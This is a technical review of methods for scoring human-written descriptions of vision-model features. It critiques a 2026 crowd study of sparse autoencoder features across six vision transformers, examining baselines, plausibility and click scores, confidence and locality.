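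The test images should come from the same grouping as the rule but exclude the images that participants saw. The description "handbag" might correlate well with feature 1456 across all of ImageNet, because most photographs contain neither a bag nor a buckle. But it would be useless within the purse class, because it fits nearly every image there.

Staying within one class also makes scoring easier. Barlow's thresholds often divide a class into two large parts, so importance sampling, which is valuable when a concept is rare, is less needed. At the crowd rate of $0.004 per rating, three people could judge all 1,300 purse images for $15.60 per description, or $1,872 for all 120. A smaller sample would also work if it covered the whole range of activations, including images just above and below the threshold. EleutherAI does something similar for language models, drawing test examples from each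 tenth of a feature's activation range and adding inactive ones.

Raters should see the description and the image but not the activation or the classifier's answer. They also need training. At a 23% error rate, one rater's labels would give a correlation of only 0.54 even for a description that perfectly separated the two halves of a class. When ratings are pooled, the prior should be the concept's estimated frequency within the class, since a prior of 5% would be far too low for buckles on purses.

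Each result would then consist of recall and precision at the rule's threshold and correlation over the full range of activations. In the invented purse example from the previous section, 485 of the 685 images above the threshold show a buckle, as do 215 of the 615 below it. "Buckle" then has a recall of 71%, a precision of 69% and, if one counts only whether each image is above or below the threshold, a correlation of 0.36. To judge whether 0.36 is good, one would compare it with the score of a description written for a different feature, which should be near zero, and with the score of a current vision-language model that saw the same pictures.

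A second practitioner should also receive only the written description and sort 20 new images into those above and below the threshold. The person who wrote the description should do the same task. If the writer does well and the reader does badly, the writer understood something about the feature that the description leaves out. If both do badly, the pictures are the more likely problem, and Barlow's display needs to change.

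At no extra cost, the researchers could use the same image labels to check whether the classifier really does worse on purses without buckles.

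## How well do people describe the features of recent vision models?

*Capability ≠ Interpretability*, which Colin and three colleagues released in May 2026, comes closest to repeating Barlow's crowd study with a score for each description. It covers much newer networks and analyses about 13,400 responses from 377 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The team excluded about 60 others who failed checks on practice trials, attention or timing. All four researchers had worked on the earlier comparison of single units with dictionary patterns, which used a forced-choice test. They began this study by looking for a flaw in that kind of test.

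### Passing a forced-choice test by elimination

As earlier forced-choice studies had noticed, people can sometimes choose correctly by ruling out the weakly activating image, without knowing what the feature detects.

To measure how much elimination helps, the researchers replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These reveal almost nothing about the feature, so people should have scored 50%. The 62 people tested on a ResNet-50 still chose correctly in 60.0% of 2,480 trials, and the 46 tested on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, did so in 53.6% of 1,840 trials. The 95% confidence intervals (58.1% to 62.0% and 51.3% to 55.9%) do not overlap, so elimination seems to work better for the ResNet-50.

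Zimmermann and colleagues had reported 83% for the ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for the ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, so ViT-B/32 now ranks higher.

The reversal depends on the choice of subtraction, though, because a network with a higher baseline has less room above it. Suppose that people recognise the pattern in a share $k$ of trials and succeed at the baseline rate $b$ in the rest. Then

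$$\text{accuracy}=k+(1-k)\,b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad k=\frac{\text{accuracy}-b}{1-b}.$$

This gives 57.5% for the ResNet-50 and 56.9% for ViT-B/32, a tie. It is safer to conclude that the test can't rank two networks whose scores are three points apart. The test also overstates how well people do, since a baseline of 50% would have given 66% and 60%. Zimmermann and colleagues found that none of the newer models they tested was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, but that comparison also used uncorrected scores.

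### Pointing and describing

The new study used two tasks that participants could not solve by ruling out a wrong answer. Participants either clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph, or described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Before answering, they saw a display much like Barlow's, with one synthetic image and nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, and a heatmap for each photograph.

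The features came from six vision transformers. ViT-B and the smaller ViT-S are supervised models, which learned from images labelled with categories. The other four are foundation models, which are trained for use in many tasks, and all are about the size of ViT-B. CLIP and SigLIP learned by matching images with text, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone.

Sparse autoencoders split each model's final representation into 7,680 features, or 3,840 for ViT-S. To get comparable features from each model, the researchers took one photograph from each of 559 broad categories and picked the three features that mattered most to how the model classified it. Some features were picked for several photographs, so this gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model. Participants described about 300 of these for each model, and the analysis included 4,470 descriptions.

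The researchers scored each click against a heatmap of the new photograph. Let $p$ be the share of the photograph with lower heatmap values than the clicked point, and $p_\mu$ the share with values below the average. The score is

$$s=\begin{cases}0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu,\\[2ex] 0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A click on a spot with average activation scores 0.5, and a click on the spot with the highest activation scores 1. If 70% of a photograph has below-average activation, a score of 0.86 means that the click fell in the 8% of the photograph with the highest activation, and 0.71 means the top 17%.

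The first version of *Capability ≠ Interpretability* stated that random clicks would average 0.5, but the formula gives $0.75-0.5\,p_\mu$, where $p_\mu$ is the share of the picture below the heatmap's average. For a tightly focused heatmap with $p_\mu = 0.8$, random clicks would average 0.35. The later version drops the statement but still treats 0.5 as chance, so the scale is somewhat harsher on focused features.

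Descriptions received two scores. For plausibility, the researchers cut a square of 96 by 96 pixels from each of the nine photographs, around the spot that activates the feature most. They then used CLIP to turn the description and the crops into vectors, and averaged the similarities:

$$P=\frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9}\cos(t,c_i)$$

Here $t$ is the vector for the text and $c_i$ is the vector for crop $i$. Descriptions paired with crops from a different feature averaged 0.19, and actual scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35. The agreement score is the average similarity between different people's descriptions of one feature. Barlow's crowd study used the same measure, but with averaged word vectors instead of vectors for whole sentences.

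### Small differences between models

The table shows the median scores for clicks, plausibility and agreement, with clicks on a scale of 0 to 100, and the average confidence.

| Model | Training | Clicks | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
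| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B on clicks, plausibility and agreement. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) also found that supervised models did better on a task of predicting where a feature will activate. But this is a companion paper by three of the same researchers, so it isn't independent confirmation.

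The difference in plausibility between models is statistically significant but small, with only 0.021 between the best and the worst. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) used CLIP to compare ImageNet photographs with class names. The similarity averaged 0.185 for random names and 0.283 for correct ones, with a standard deviation of 0.034 among the correct ones. The median description of a ViT-S feature is 91% of the way from the random average to the correct one, and the median for SigLIP is 69%. This comparison is rough, because the two studies used different pictures and perhaps different versions of CLIP, but it suggests that people usually wrote something that fitted the photographs, whichever model the feature came from.

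Fitting the photographs is a low standard, however. In an example from the paper, the researchers thought that "stingray's bulging eyes" captured a feature better than "stingray". The longer description scores 0.29 against the crops and the shorter one 0.261, a larger difference than the one between the best and worst models. Yet "stingray" also scores above the median for DINOv2, DINOv3 and SigLIP, although it leaves out the eyes.

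Agreement differs more clearly between ViT-B and the foundation models, by 0.06 to 0.09. But the researchers give no baseline for descriptions of different features, so it is hard to judge how large that difference is.

The click results depend partly on the heatmap method. When the researchers scored the same clicks with heatmaps from a second method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell from second place to fourth. Participants had studied heatmaps from the first method, which may explain why all the scores fell, but not why some fell more than others. The paper also reports no control in which people clicked without seeing an explanation. Someone who always clicks on the main object might do quite well, much as people in the forced-choice control did without useful reference images.

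### A model as the judge

CLIP is both the judge of plausibility and one of the six models under test, which may have helped its own features. With CLIP as judge, its features rank first among the foundation models. When the researchers instead used BLIP, another model that compares images with text, CLIP's features scored 0.316, well below the 0.37 of both DINO models. The finding about supervised models is much more secure, because both scored higher than all four foundation models with each of the seven judges the researchers tried.

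Whoever the judge is, plausibility, like other scores that use only the most activating images, also can't detect a description that is too broad. The researchers say that a model like DINOv2 offers no reliable way to test whether a sentence matches one of its features. That is true of the model on its own, but human raters could have made that judgment, as they did in *Beyond Top Activations*. Skipping this step is understandable, since scoring all 4,470 descriptions at that study's estimate of $2.16 each would have cost about $9,700, roughly seven times what the team paid its participants.

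The score's change of name between versions reflects this limit. The first version called it "nameability" and described it as a measure of accuracy. The later version calls it "plausibility" and uses it to measure only whether a description is compatible with what the participant saw.

### Confident but wrong

People were most confident about DINOv2 of the six models, yet it ranked last on clicks and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Some of these differences are very small. DINOv2 trails SigLIP by 0.4 points on clicks and DINOv3 by 0.001 on plausibility, and average confidence varies by only 0.3 points on the five-point scale. Still, the other scores don't explain why people were most confident about DINOv2.

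This is direct evidence against measuring success by workers' confidence, as Barlow's crowd study did. Workers' average confidence was above that study's threshold of 3 for all six models here, and DINOv2 would have looked best by that measure.

The paper's appendix shows examples of features that participants named confidently but inaccurately, and others that they named well but were unsure about. The researchers do not report how common either kind is. Accuracy here is measured by the plausibility score, which relies on CLIP.

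The paper reports that confidence correlates weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30). The six averages in the table give rank correlations of 0.26 and −0.20, so the published figures were probably calculated across individual features. If so, confident descriptions tend to be a little better, but confidence accounts for only about 12% of the variation in plausibility. An engineer could use it to decide which descriptions to check first, but it is too weak a guide to justify skipping any.

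### Why some models are easier

In the paper, a model's performance on other tasks did not predict how well people understood its features. The correlations between people's understanding and model performance were −0.48 to −0.60 for ImageNet accuracy, −0.54 to −0.77 for segmentation (outlining objects), and close to zero for a test of grouping parts into objects. None of these correlations is statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that capability and interpretability are largely independent.

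With only six models, though, a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be statistically significant. The strongest one, −0.77, has a 95% confidence interval of −0.97 to 0.11, so more capable models could well have features that are harder to understand. The study does show that high capability doesn't make features easy to describe.

The best predictor was locality, the degree to which a feature's activation is concentrated in a small part of the image. The researchers measured it with the Hoyer index,

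$$H(x)=\frac{\sqrt n-\|x\|_1/\|x\|_2}{\sqrt n-1},$$

where $x$ is the list of heatmap values and $n$ is how many there are. The norm $\|x\|_1$ is the sum of the values, and $\|x\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. In a heatmap of 100 cells, $H$ is 1 if a single cell is active, 0.89 if four cells are equally active, 0.56 if 25 are, and 0 if all of them are. The index ignores whether the active cells are next to each other.

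Average locality correlated at 0.91 with the click score, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. This makes sense because people can see what to name when a hot spot is small, but have to guess what the highlighted regions share when a heatmap is diffuse. The results for DINOv3, whose training promotes local features, only partly support this idea. It scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 on clicks but about the same on plausibility, so its features may be easier to locate without being much easier to name.

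These correlations are based on six averages, so they don't show that focused features are easier than diffuse ones within the same model. That comparison matters for a tool like Barlow, which has to choose among the features of one network. The researchers also compared eleven properties of the models with three scores each, and with so many comparisons, only the link between locality and plausibility is strong enough to rule out chance with much confidence.

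Models also tended to score higher if their judgments of broad similarity matched people's, for instance on whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. Matching people's judgments of fine visual differences had no clear effect. The researchers suggest that foundation models may have developed "superhuman" features that work well but mean little to people. A simpler explanation is that supervised models learn to sort photographs into categories that already have names, so their features may stay closer to those categories and be easier to put into words.

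### Important features are not failure features

If that explanation is right, the easiest features to describe may be among the least useful for explaining failures. A feature that responds to traffic lights is easy to name, but an engineer learns almost nothing from a rule that the classifier misses traffic lights when that feature's activation is low. Barlow's more useful rules involve a buckle or greenery, which vary among images of the same class.

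The study chose features for their importance to a prediction, whereas Barlow chooses them for their relation to errors. The two sets of features probably overlap, because a feature that supports a correct label is often weak when the classifier fails. However, the first version of the paper lists selecting important features as a source of bias, and nobody has repeated the study with features chosen for their relation to errors. Participants also saw no thresholds or failure clusters, so they did only the first half of what Barlow's users do.

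The participants were lay people who spent 10 to 13 minutes on the whole experiment. Practitioners might write more careful descriptions, although experts did no better than lay people in the forced-choice study by Borowski and colleagues. The selection of features may limit the findings more than the use of lay people does.

The features also depend on the training run. When the researchers trained a second autoencoder on each model from a different random start, only about half of the features of CLIP and DINOv3 had a close match in the new set, compared with 84% for DINOv2. An engineer who retrains the autoencoder may therefore have to name many features again. Leaving out the unmatched features changed no model's click score by more than 3.3 points, so those features weren't consistently harder to locate.

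### Do other studies agree?

Pach and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoder features with people, but didn't ask them to describe the features. Instead, 71 Mechanical Turk workers compared 1,000 pairs of image sets, each set containing the 16 photographs that most activate one feature. Three workers judged each pair, choosing the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". In 79.0% of cases, the majority chose the set whose feature had the higher monosemanticity score, which measures how alike a feature's activating images are. This agreement rose from 56% when the two features had nearly equal scores to over 90% when their scores were very different.

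Most autoencoder features scored higher than the model's original units, which supports using them in studies like this one. But a feature can be easy to misname even when its images are very similar, as with the wires against the sky.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) found that the average monosemanticity score hardly distinguishes trained autoencoders from untrained ones, or even from random activations. This doesn't contradict the user study, because a score can rank two features correctly without showing whether an autoencoder has learned anything. Chiaburu and colleagues also found no strong correlation between this score and how well descriptions predicted activations.

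Klotz and colleagues compared features with labels that people had already given to images, such as the colour and pattern of each part of a bird, rather than asking people to describe the features. For each label, they looked for up to three features that together were active on the right images. The best matches did much worse at detecting the labels than a simple classifier trained on the same representations. The model therefore holds information about bird parts that does not appear as separate features, so people have no feature to name for it. A feature may still be easy to describe even if no label matches it, so these results do not measure how well people would do.

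The size of the autoencoder also mattered. Klotz and colleagues tested autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 features and recommend moderate sizes. Among autoencoders of the kind Colin's team used, larger ones matched the bird labels better, up to 2,048 features, but their matched features responded less reliably when the labelled detail changed. Colin's team used 7,680 features for most models. Smaller autoencoders might have given people features that were easier to describe, although the best size may differ because Colin's team trained theirs on ImageNet rather than bird photographs.

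Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one detail of a photograph at a time, for example turning a plain breast into a spotted one while keeping the rest of the bird, its pose and the background. They checked the edits with software and by hand. A feature that detects spots should become active in the edited picture, and one that detects plain breasts should become inactive. Researchers could test people's descriptions in the same way. If a participant writes "spotted breast" but adding spots doesn't raise the feature's activation, the description is probably wrong, however well it fits the nine photographs.
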